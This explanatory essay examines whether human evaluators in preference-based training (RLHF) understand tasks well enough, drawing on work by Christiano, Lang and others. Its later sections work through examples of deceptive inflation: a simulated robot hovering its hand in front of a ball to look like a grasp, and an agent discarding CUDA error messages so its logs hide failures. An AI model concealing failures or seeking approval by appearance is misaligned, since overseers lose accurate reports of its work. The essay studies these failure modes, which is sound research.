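# Whether human teachers understand a task well enough for preference feedback to teach what they intend

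## What a preference comparison teaches and where the teacher can fall short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and marks the better one. A model is fitted to many such judgements to predict which outputs people will prefer, and the AI system is then trained to produce those outputs. The method is attractive because nobody has to write out what makes an answer good. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) called it the central method for fine-tuning large language models in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it.

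In the literature, the people who judge a system's behaviour are called evaluators, labellers or annotators. They are in effect the system's teachers, and it can learn what they want only if their judgements convey it. That depends on how well they understand the task, the behaviour they are judging and their own aims.

### From comparisons to behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that later work follows. The researchers trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games using three processes that ran at the same time. The system acts according to its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do. The software takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from this behaviour and shows them to a teacher, who picks one, calls them equal or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the software drops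 the pair. A neural network called the reward model learns from these answers to give scores that predict the teacher's choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted score. The new policy produces new clips for the teacher to compare, and the cycle repeats.

The contractors who served as teachers had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. Between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough for the system to learn most of the tasks. Their comparisons covered less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. This saves human time, but it also means the reward model applies a teacher's mistake to behaviour that no person has looked at.

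Developers train chatbots in the same steps, using conversations instead of clips. They often add a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

### What the learner infers from a choice

To get from choices to scores, the learner needs an assumption about how teachers choose. This is its choice model, and the standard one, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is:

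P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(a) − G(b))))

Here a and b are the two behaviours, and P(a preferred to b) is the probability that the teacher picks a. G(a) and G(b) are their true returns, meaning the total value each would have by the teacher's own aims if every relevant fact about it were known. exp is the exponential function, and β is a positive number for how consistently the teacher picks the better option. When β is near zero, the teacher picks almost at random, and when it is very large, the teacher almost always picks the better behaviour, even if it is only slightly better. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

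The learner runs the formula backwards:

G(a) − G(b) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If β is 2 and teachers pick a in 88% of comparisons, a is worth 1 more than b. A single comparison gives only an order; the size of the gap comes from how often teachers waver. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate an earlier proof of how far this goes. If teachers see everything and choose as the formula describes, then enough comparisons fix the return of every behaviour, except for one constant added to them all. The constant makes no difference to which policy is best. So under those conditions comparisons teach all that the training needs, and the trouble starts when the conditions fail.

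### The hand in front of the ball

Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described an early failure in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the Atari and robot experiments. A simulated robot was meant to grasp an object (a ball in later retellings) while teachers watched on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and teachers approved of it. The team solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that teachers could judge depth. Amodei, Christiano and Ray acknowledged that the method can do no better than the teacher's sense of what correct behaviour looks like, and that a teacher who doesn't understand the task well may give less useful feedback.

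The post gives no error rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. A grasp is worth 1, hovering in front of the ball and doing nothing are each worth 0, and β is 2. The teacher always recognises a real grasp, but when the hand only hovers, the teacher believes with probability 0.9 that it is holding the ball.

| Behaviour | True value | Value the teacher expects |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
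| Hovering | 0 | 0.9 |
| Real grasp | 1 | 1 |
| Attempted grasp, 70% successful | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Lang and colleagues model such a teacher by putting the expected value, the perceived return, into the choice formula where the true return stood. Hovering then beats doing nothing in 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or 86%, of comparisons, though the two are equally worthless and ought to split the votes evenly. A real grasp beats hovering in 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, when it ought to win 88%. (If the 0.9 is instead the share of viewings in which a teacher is wholly taken in, both figures fall by less than two points.)

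The teacher still ranks the real grasp first, so a robot that could always grasp the ball would have no reason to hover. But grasping is hard. If attempts succeed 70% of the time, and failures are obvious because the ball rolls away, an attempt earns 0.7 on average. Hovering earns 0.9 every time and takes no skill, so the robot hovers and never grasps the ball, though it could have succeeded in 70% of attempts.

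The outcome depends on whether the robot's success rate exceeds the teacher's confidence in the illusion. If the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time, even this teacher's feedback would favor real grasping. But a robot early in its training drops nearly everything, and one that has learned to hover instead gets little practice at anything else.

### Why more labels do not cure it

Suppose the learner collects 100 comparisons between hovering and doing nothing. Chance leaves its estimate of hovering's score uncertain by about 0.14 (one standard error). With 10,000 comparisons the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.014, but the estimate closes in on 0.9, which is the wrong score. The extra labels even do some harm here. If the learner already scores attempts correctly at 0.7, the small sample gives it about one chance in twelve of scoring hovering lower than that by luck and going for the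 ball, and the large sample removes that chance. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when each behaviour always produces the same picture for the teacher, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the teacher, whatever its real worth.

The teacher's error in this example is a bias, meaning that it goes in the same direction each time. Noise, such as a slip of the finger, has no consistent direction. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that teachers answer at random in 10% of comparisons. A teacher who made such slips but could judge depth would still prefer the grasp to hovering 84% of the time, and enough labels would produce the correct ranking.

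Preference learning can work despite many random errors in the labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model as the teacher and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy runs, random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels. The best true score the learner could reach still rose slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it did with clean labels. The paper's proof suggests that this happens because independent reversals average out over many comparisons when each answer is ranked by the share it wins. The experiment involved no people, and there was nothing the simulated teacher consistently failed to notice, so the result is encouraging only about random errors.

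Collecting more labels does not remove bias, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show with a simple formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of the labels comes from teachers whose probability of choosing option a has shifted by δ, the pooled probability moves from p to p + fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a pair that should split evenly splits 53 to 47. They worry that distressing work changes what labellers reward. That remains a hypothesis, and the figures are illustrative, but the formula applies to any systematic error.

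They also show that the shift survives even when every teacher judges independently. Shared conditions cause a separate problem by reducing how much information the teachers provide. In their example, 1,000 teachers who work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each group, carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Checking whether teachers agree doesn't help either, because everyone who watches the robot through the same camera makes the same mistake, and their agreement looks like a sign of good feedback.

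*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compares random and systematic rating errors in a simulation. The learner combines scores from several judges to predict human ratings, some of which the experimenters corrupted. Random errors of up to three points did less harm than consistent shifts of up to two points or a compressed rating scale. With half the ratings corrupted, the systematic distortions pushed the learner's R², a measure of how much of the variation in ratings it explains, below 0.40.

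Those were ratings, and comparisons avoid one of these distortions. A teacher who marks everything two points too high still prefers the same outputs, because the excess cancels when they compare two. The robot's trick does distort a comparison, because it inflates the teacher's estimate of only one clip.

### Seeing, assessing and stating a value

The camera angle is only one reason a teacher can fall short. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats the value of a behaviour as a weighted sum of the features the teacher cares about. Each feature contributes the extent to which the behaviour has it, multiplied by how much the teacher likes it. A teacher can fail at three points in working out that sum.

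The teacher may not see everything the system did, as in the robot-hand case. This problem is called partial observation, and the solution is to give the teacher a better view, as the white lines did.

A teacher can also see everything and still be unable to assess it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The teacher can see every line but lacks the competence to say whether the proof has the feature "correct", and observing more would not help. Extra time does not always help either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people who checked machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, although they had as long as they liked. In practice, this problem overlaps with that of not seeing enough, because a teacher who has only a few seconds for a long document has, for most purposes, not seen it.

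Finally, the teacher may know exactly what a behaviour is like but be unable to put a number on it. A reader can tell that one translation is more accurate and another more graceful without knowing how many points either quality deserves. In RLHF, the teacher only has to say which translation is better, and the reward model assigns the numbers. This assumes that the teacher already values one translation more than the other, rather than forming a preference only when asked.

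So the comparison format was designed to help teachers who have difficulty stating a value. It doesn't help a teacher who cannot see or assess the behavior, and the ease of the question may even hide the problem, since such a teacher can still choose one of the two clips without hesitation.

### Disagreement and poor generalisation

Two other faults in RLHF can look like a failure of the teacher's understanding. The first is that teachers disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of comparisons in which several people judged each pair, and found real divergence in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Mistakes caused a minority of the disagreements, and more than three quarters involved matters such as length, technical level or a vague request. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one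 system produced 356 words of considerations and another produced 53 words, and people differ over which they want.

Someone who likes the short answer hasn't misunderstood anything. A workable test for telling a mistake from a difference in taste is whether the teacher would change the label after learning all the facts. Seeing the robot from the side would change it, but seeing the necklace from the side would not. The learner can't apply this test. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predict a clear winner for pairs that people disagreed about, much as they do for pairs that everyone agreed on, even when the training data includes every individual vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) groups disagreement and human irrationality together as "hidden context", which is reasonable from the learner's side because in both cases it lacks something that shaped the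 label. But better information helps a mistaken teacher, while a divided group needs some way to decide whose taste counts.

The other fault lies in the reward model, which can go wrong even when every label is correct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model as the standard of truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one, so no label could be wrong. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then selected answers by the learned score. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of n candidates, the true score followed d(a − bd), where a and b are fitted constants and d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selection has moved from the system's original outputs. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b).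 Beyond that point, selection increasingly favours answers that the learned model scores too highly.

This teacher always knew the right answer, and the training still overshot. However, more comparisons reduced the error. Gao and colleagues got higher true scores and less overshooting with more data, and Aouad and colleagues found that the peak was still rising at 300,000 comparisons. More comparisons would not change the robot's 0.9, because its reward model has already learned exactly what its teacher believes.

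## The view that people can judge what they cannot specify

Teachers can give useful comparisons without understanding everything about a task. Someone who can't do a backflip or describe one in terms of joint angles and forces can still see whether a gymnast has landed it. The optimistic view of preference feedback depends on this difference between recognising success and specifying it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the teacher to a sports coach, whose feedback often helps a professional athlete even though the coach can't perform at the athlete's level.

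Specifying a goal for a machine can be difficult. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Its programmer would have to express a well-scrambled egg as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. Demonstrating the task is no easier if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's.

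### The backflip experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried their method on behaviours the simulator did not score. In the best-known case, the researchers watched pairs of short clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and picked whichever looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. A different robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent in a driving game learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300, though changes in the scenery confused it.

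The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so they knew exactly how the system would use their answers. The goal could also be written as a formula. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded backflip reward from Christiano and colleagues' work, which gave the robot more reward for completing more flips in a given time. The backflip experiment therefore shows that an hour of watching can replace the work of finding a formula, but not whether some goals have no formula.

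Better evidence that outsiders can teach comes from eight simulated robot tasks that had a score the learner could not see. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm gave the feedback on six of the tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the score itself. Depending on the task, human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as those of a simulated teacher that always picked the higher-scoring clip.

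Human feedback sometimes worked better than the score. In the driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, whereas a learner that relied on the game's score had to overtake by luck before it could learn anything. A four-legged robot learned faster from people than from the simulated teacher because the people had been told to favour clips in which it stood upright, so whoever wrote the instructions deserves some of the credit.

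In the game Qbert, however, human feedback never got the player past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Pong, when the researchers collected all the simulated feedback at the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. A teacher has to keep judging as the behaviour changes, because early clips may not show the mistakes that matter later.

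### Why judging should be easier than doing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) generalised this idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assuming that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Evaluation may take less labour or fewer insights. For example, people can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to fill in.

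Their main argument concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. A Go player who wins after 200 moves may not know which of them won the game. A teacher has to know this, at least roughly, to demonstrate good play, but not to judge results, because the system learns through reinforcement learning, by trial and error, which moves tend to lead to good results. This is also why a system trained on judgements can become much better than its teacher, which rarely happens when a system copies demonstrations.

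Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception when the output is a bare yes or no, because the teacher can check it only by answering the question independently. They argue that asking for an explanation restores the advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This seems right for a sudoku, but it's less certain for an explanation so long that the teacher could miss a mistake.

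### What unlimited comparisons would fix

Easy judgements are of little use if they carry too little information. The proof that they can carry enough comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It assumes a teacher who sees both behaviours in full and follows the standard choice model, and a learner with enough comparisons to know P, the exact probability that the teacher picks a over b, for every pair. Lang and colleagues note how simple the core of the argument is. Inverting the choice formula turns each P into a difference in return, and the differences are enough to rebuild the returns:

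G(a) = G(r) + [G(a) − G(r)]

Here r is any one behaviour, used as a reference point. The inverted formula supplies the value in the brackets, so G(r) is the only unknown in each return. Changing G(r) shifts the average return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. If β is also unknown, so is the scale of the returns, but multiplying them all by the same positive factor doesn't change the best policy.

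This teacher never has to state a goal or know how the system produced the behaviour, but must sometimes pick the worse option. Skalse and colleagues point out that someone who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the options, not how much better one is than another, and the order isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance.

Suppose a robot can fetch a plain meal for certain, or try for a better one and succeed 60% of the time, returning with nothing when it fails. Nothing is worth 0 and the better meal is worth 1, so the robot should gamble only if the plain meal is worth less than 0.6. An infallible teacher prefers the plain meal to nothing every time, whether it is worth 0.5 or 0.8. A teacher who follows the choice model with β at 2 prefers it 73% of the time if it is worth 0.5 and 83% of the time if it is worth 0.8, and from those percentages the learner can tell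 whether to gamble. (Asking the infallible teacher to compare gambles, and not just meals, would also work.)

Random error does little harm under these conditions, because the learner needs only the share of comparisons in which the teacher picks each option, and chance deviations in that share cancel out as independent comparisons accumulate. Slips unrelated to the options do shift the share, but the learner can correct for them. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the share becomes 0.9P + 0.05, so subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9 recovers P. With β at 2, a learner that did not make this correction would estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.84. It would still rank the pair correctly but might misjudge a close gamble.

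Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on exactly how the teacher wavers, and they doubt that real people waver exactly as the model assumes. The result also covers only the environment in which the comparisons took place, because comparisons don't limit the value of a step that could never occur there. If a driving simulator has no ice, no number of labels from it can determine how much the learner should value slowing down on ice.

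### What a user's partial knowledge is worth

Real users differ greatly from the teacher in the proof. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much user feedback can still help. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing one name with another or reversing a logical condition. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without simulated user feedback, and an AI judge checked whether the error was gone.

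| Feedback given | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a sample of 400 answers. (Elsewhere the paper gives the smaller model's rates without and with full feedback as 42.7% and 77.9%, which is a gain of over 30 points either way.)

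The row for "something is wrong" is the most relevant here because it represents a teacher who recognises a failure but can't say anything more about it. Even this minimal feedback helped, especially with the smaller model. But the simulated feedback came from the model that had planted the error, so it was always correct, whereas a real user may complain about a correct answer.

The researchers also tested 1,000 samples from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because the AI judge agreed well with a human annotator on the planted errors (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

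Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model could judge its own work without the user. They asked the larger model to choose between two of the smaller model's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had also fixed without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. So the model was worse at noticing the errors it couldn't fix alone, which are the cases where a person's knowledge adds most.

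The same result only partly supports the optimistic view. With 72.2% accuracy, the model could often recognise a correction that it hadn't been able to make unaided. But judging was harder where producing a correction was harder, and the advantage nearly disappeared in a tougher test, where both revisions came from the larger model and a stronger judge picked the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. These judges were AI systems, and people may have different blind spots. The study also tested only how models revise answers. The researchers expect similar results from training on feedback, but they did not try it.

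### Long reports, proofs and programs

The case for judgement therefore depends on teachers who can see and assess the behaviour, whose errors are random, and who keep judging as the system changes. Teachers can judge a backflip easily because they see within two seconds whether it succeeded, but much of the work people now give AI systems takes far longer to assess.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. On 220 of these tasks, experts estimated that the work took 404 minutes on average, while reviewing an AI system's version took 109. Judging was still easier than producing, taking about a quarter of the time, but it took far longer than the few seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed. Expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement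 probably reflects taste, since they also weighed style and format.

Reviewers can also be quick because they miss things. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. The specialists had proposed the questions, in fields where they had published, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest and put a deliberate error in four-fifths of these hidden claims. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds of weighing evidence from AI checkers, so they seem to have been better at assessing objections than at finding them.

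Checking one claim can take hours, according to Huang and colleagues, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. A teacher who compares two reports doesn't have to check every claim, but if the errors in both reports are hard to see, the teacher will choose based on something other than those errors.

Mathematical proofs should be relatively easy to judge, since a proof is an explanation that others can check. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Two or three specialists graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it, and at least one solution passed for seven of the problems. The experts were able to judge this work, and they did most of the refereeing at a two-day meeting. But they repeatedly noticed that the AI systems explained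 routine steps in detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who took thoroughness as a sign of correctness would be reassured by the routine steps and could miss errors in the hard ones.

Experts can miss errors too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. This account comes from the tool's makers. The main conclusions survived correction, but the reviewers had approved faulty arguments for them. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI thought one of its proofs was probably correct and reconsidered after experts criticised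 it.

The way AI systems write may add to the difficulty. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites mathematicians who complain that AI proofs are "not written for humans", and its comparison with Euclid's *Elements* found that AI proofs of more complex propositions were more likely to differ from human ones. Software such as Lean can do much of the checking by verifying every step of a proof written in its formal language, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the published theorem.

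There is less evidence that people can judge programs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted people to compare the revised answers about code and mathematics, but found this "prohibitively difficult" because the answers were long and the topics required broad expertise. Those were answers to single requests, and a large program has many more places where a reader could miss an error.

How well a teacher can judge a program depends largely on whether they read it or run it. In one example from the study, the original answer contains a database command that deletes inactive accounts, and the corrupted version leaves out the condition, so it deletes every account. A reader who doesn't know the database language may not notice that anything is missing. A user who runs the command on a test copy will see the failure at once, even if they couldn't write the correct version. But a security hole may never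 show up in ordinary use, so the teacher has to read the code to find it.

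## The view that teachers misjudge what the AI has done

People often rate an AI system's work after seeing only part of it. A user can give a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or thumbs down without opening the web pages the chatbot read, and a coding agent does much of its work in the background. Lang and colleagues analyzed mathematically what preference training does when teachers judge from such partial views. They conclude that it can reward a system for seeming to do well at the expense of doing well, even when the teacher knows that some of the work is hidden and allows for it.

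### How a belief becomes a reward

In the theory, the teacher sees some trace of a behaviour, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The perceived return is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the teacher thinks each possibility is:

G_obs(a) = Σ B(h | o(a)) × G(h)

Here a is the behaviour that occurred, and o(a) is what the teacher saw of it. The sum runs over every behaviour h that might have occurred. B(h | o(a)) is the probability the teacher gives to h after seeing o(a), and G(h) is the true return of h. Suppose a teacher comes home to a clear kitchen counter and thinks it 80% likely that the robot washed the dishes (worth 10) and 20% likely that it threw them away (worth −20). The perceived return is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, whichever the robot did.

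The belief can be any set of probabilities that adds up to one, so the theory covers gullible teachers as well as suspicious ones. The teacher compares two behaviours by the standard choice model, with perceived returns in place of true ones. The learner assumes that the teacher saw everything, and inverts the formula in the usual way:

(1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(a) − G_obs(b)

Reward learning treats the difference in return inferred from a teacher's comparison of behaviours a and b as a difference in true return. Comparing every behaviour a with the same b gives each one's perceived return, up to a constant, and reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average perceived return. Two behaviours that look the same to the teacher get the same score, however different they are. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that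 trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same target.

The derivation assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given behaviour always leaves the same trace. Different behaviours may still leave the same trace. The assumption would fail if, for example, the teacher saw a randomly chosen page of a long log. The share of teachers who prefer a would then be an average over many pages. Because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, the inverted formula would no longer give the perceived return exactly. The problem might be just as bad in that case, but this proof doesn't cover it.

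### Two ways of gaining approval

The perceived return can be too high or too low. Lang and colleagues give each kind of mistake its own measure:

E⁺(a) = max(0, G_obs(a) − G(a))

E⁻(a) = max(0, G(a) − G_obs(a))

E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ the underestimation error. For any one behaviour at least one of them is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ is simply the perceived return minus the true return. The same holds for a policy's averages. If J is a policy's average true return and J_obs its average perceived return, then:

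average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Two kinds of bad behaviour follow, both defined relative to a reference policy, here the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if teachers overestimate it more than they overestimate the reference policy and its perceived return is higher, as with the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball. A policy shows overjustification if teachers underestimate it less than they underestimate the reference policy but its true return is lower. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting going through last week's work in great detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but the student is worse off because there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

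Neither definition includes intention. Lang and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and training can select such a policy even if the system has no plan to mislead.

Their theorem concerns cases in which ordinary RLHF goes wrong. If observations are deterministic, a policy that is best by perceived return but not by true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best by true return but not by perceived return.

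The proof uses the gap J_obs − J, which is larger for the first policy because that policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. The gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

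The theorem sorts failures into types, but it doesn't show how common or serious they are. The labels also cover more than their names suggest. In one of the paper's examples, teachers can't tell the best of four options from a disastrous one, so they mark both down. The system instead chooses a middling option that can't be mistaken for the disaster, and teachers slightly underrate it. This counts as overjustification because teachers would have underrated the best option far more, but "playing safe" might be a better description, since the system hasn't justified anything to anyone.

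### The hidden CUDA error

Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that sets up a computer. After installing drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA (the software that lets programs run calculations on the chip) normally, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. The teacher sees only the log. A successful installation appears in the log with either command. If the installation fails and the error messages are discarded, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

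Installing the drivers adds 1 to the return, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 5 + r if the failure is hidden, where r is how much the teacher minds the concealment itself. The total return is therefore 11 for success, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a visible failure and −4 − r for a hidden one.

Let s be the teacher's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA. The perceived return of the silent log is:

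(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r)

Hiding errors makes no difference when the installation works. When it fails, the agent gets −4 if the failure is visible and 1 − s(5 + r) if it is hidden. Hiding therefore pays as long as:

s < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, a teacher prefers a silent log to an admitted failure unless they think the chance that the log conceals a failure is above 5/6, or about 83%. Even a teacher who is 80% sure of a concealed failure prefers the silent log, because there is a 20% chance that nothing went wrong. The threshold falls to 50% if r is 5 and to 25% if r is 15.

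The table shows the averages when the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and the teacher's suspicion is 50%.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | Average true return | Average perceived return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary RLHF selects the last policy, under which the agent hides its failures. This is deceptive inflation, since the teacher's average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5. The true loss is only 0.5, because it equals the failure rate multiplied by r, which measures how much the teacher minds concealment. When r is low, the teacher must be very suspicious to prevent concealment, but little is at stake. Concealment is more dangerous when the teacher would mind it a great deal but suspects little. With r at 15 and suspicion at 10%, the agent still hides its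 failures, and its work is worth −4 on average when it could have been worth 3.5.

Greater suspicion solves the problem in this version of the example, but it fails when the installation is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success is below one in three, the attempt isn't worth making and the agent should stop after the drivers. Suppose the chance is 10%, r is 1 and the teacher's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is worth 1, but the teacher takes the silent log as a sign of concealment and values stopping at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the teacher values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, which is a case of overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding one.

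A more trusting teacher wouldn't solve this, because below 83% suspicion the agent goes back to trying and hiding. Stopping isn't the winning policy at any level of suspicion, because an agent that stops always leaves the silent log, while one that tries and hides sometimes leaves a visible success and otherwise leaves the same silent log.

### When silence is good news

In the companion example, an empty log can hide a success rather than a failure. An agent installs Python, a programming language, and should then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, only errors appear in the log, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which shows that the installation worked but fills the log with detail the teacher would rather not read.

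For the teacher, installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failed installation subtracts 1, and the verbose log subtracts r. With r at 1 and a 50% chance of success, the quiet installation is best, with an average reward of 2, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one and 0 for skipping NumPy. But RLHF never selects it. If the teacher thinks there is less than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, the agent uses the verbose log to prove that it did the work. If the teacher thinks the chance is higher, the agent skips NumPy, because it gets the credit for a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure.

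A trusting teacher does more damage here than a suspicious one, since skipping NumPy loses 2 and the verbose log loses only 0.5. Together, the two examples support changing what the teacher sees, but not any general rule about how trusting a teacher should be. If the log recorded every attempt and its result in one line, none of these problems would arise.

### Whether a better-informed teacher would escape

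Lang and colleagues also prove a result that limits their theory. If the teacher knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly about probabilities, the average return the teacher perceives equals the average true return. The teacher may still misjudge individual cases, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

In the CUDA example, a teacher who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides its failures would read every silent log as a failure and, with r at 1, correctly value it at −5. If the same teacher knew that another agent always stops after installing the drivers, they would correctly value an identical log at 1.

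Lang and colleagues consider such a teacher unrealistic, and nobody could have this knowledge of a large neural network, especially one that changes throughout training. A teacher with it wouldn't need to watch the system, because they could work out the policy's average value directly. A weaker version of the idea may still be useful. Teachers warned that the current system often hides errors would become more suspicious, perhaps enough that the system would gain nothing by hiding them. The theory doesn't describe this process, because it treats the teacher's beliefs as fixed. The warning would also need updating once the system stopped hiding errors, because the same suspicion would then count against a system that sensibly did nothing.

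A second objection is that the teachers in the examples are tables of probabilities, not people. The researchers trained a reward model on the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of behaviours, then computed the best policy for that reward model. As they varied the teacher's beliefs and the size of the penalty, the agent's behaviour changed where the formulas predicted in every CUDA case and in all but four NumPy cases. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it would take experiments with human judges to find out how suspicious real people are of a silent log, and whether they weigh a possible hidden failure in anything like the way the formula assumes.

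Lang and colleagues answer that their model of the teacher is optimistic. The modelled teacher has stable values, considers everything that might have happened, correctly averages the value of those possibilities, and usually picks the option with the higher average. The researchers acknowledge that people don't behave like this, and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the theory.

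That expectation is not a theorem and could be wrong in particular cases. In the first example, a teacher could stop the agent from hiding errors without calculating anything, by following a crude rule such as always marking down a log that does not mention CUDA. But in another of the paper's examples, no rule would help. Two outcomes look identical to the teacher, so they must get the same score. The better one is slightly harder to reach, and a system that aims for it occasionally ends up somewhere visibly different. If the score is high, the system therefore aims for the worse one, which it can reach every time. If the score is low, it avoids both. Whatever feedback the teacher gives, they cannot get the best outcome, because they cannot tell the two apart.

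### Seeing everything and missing the error

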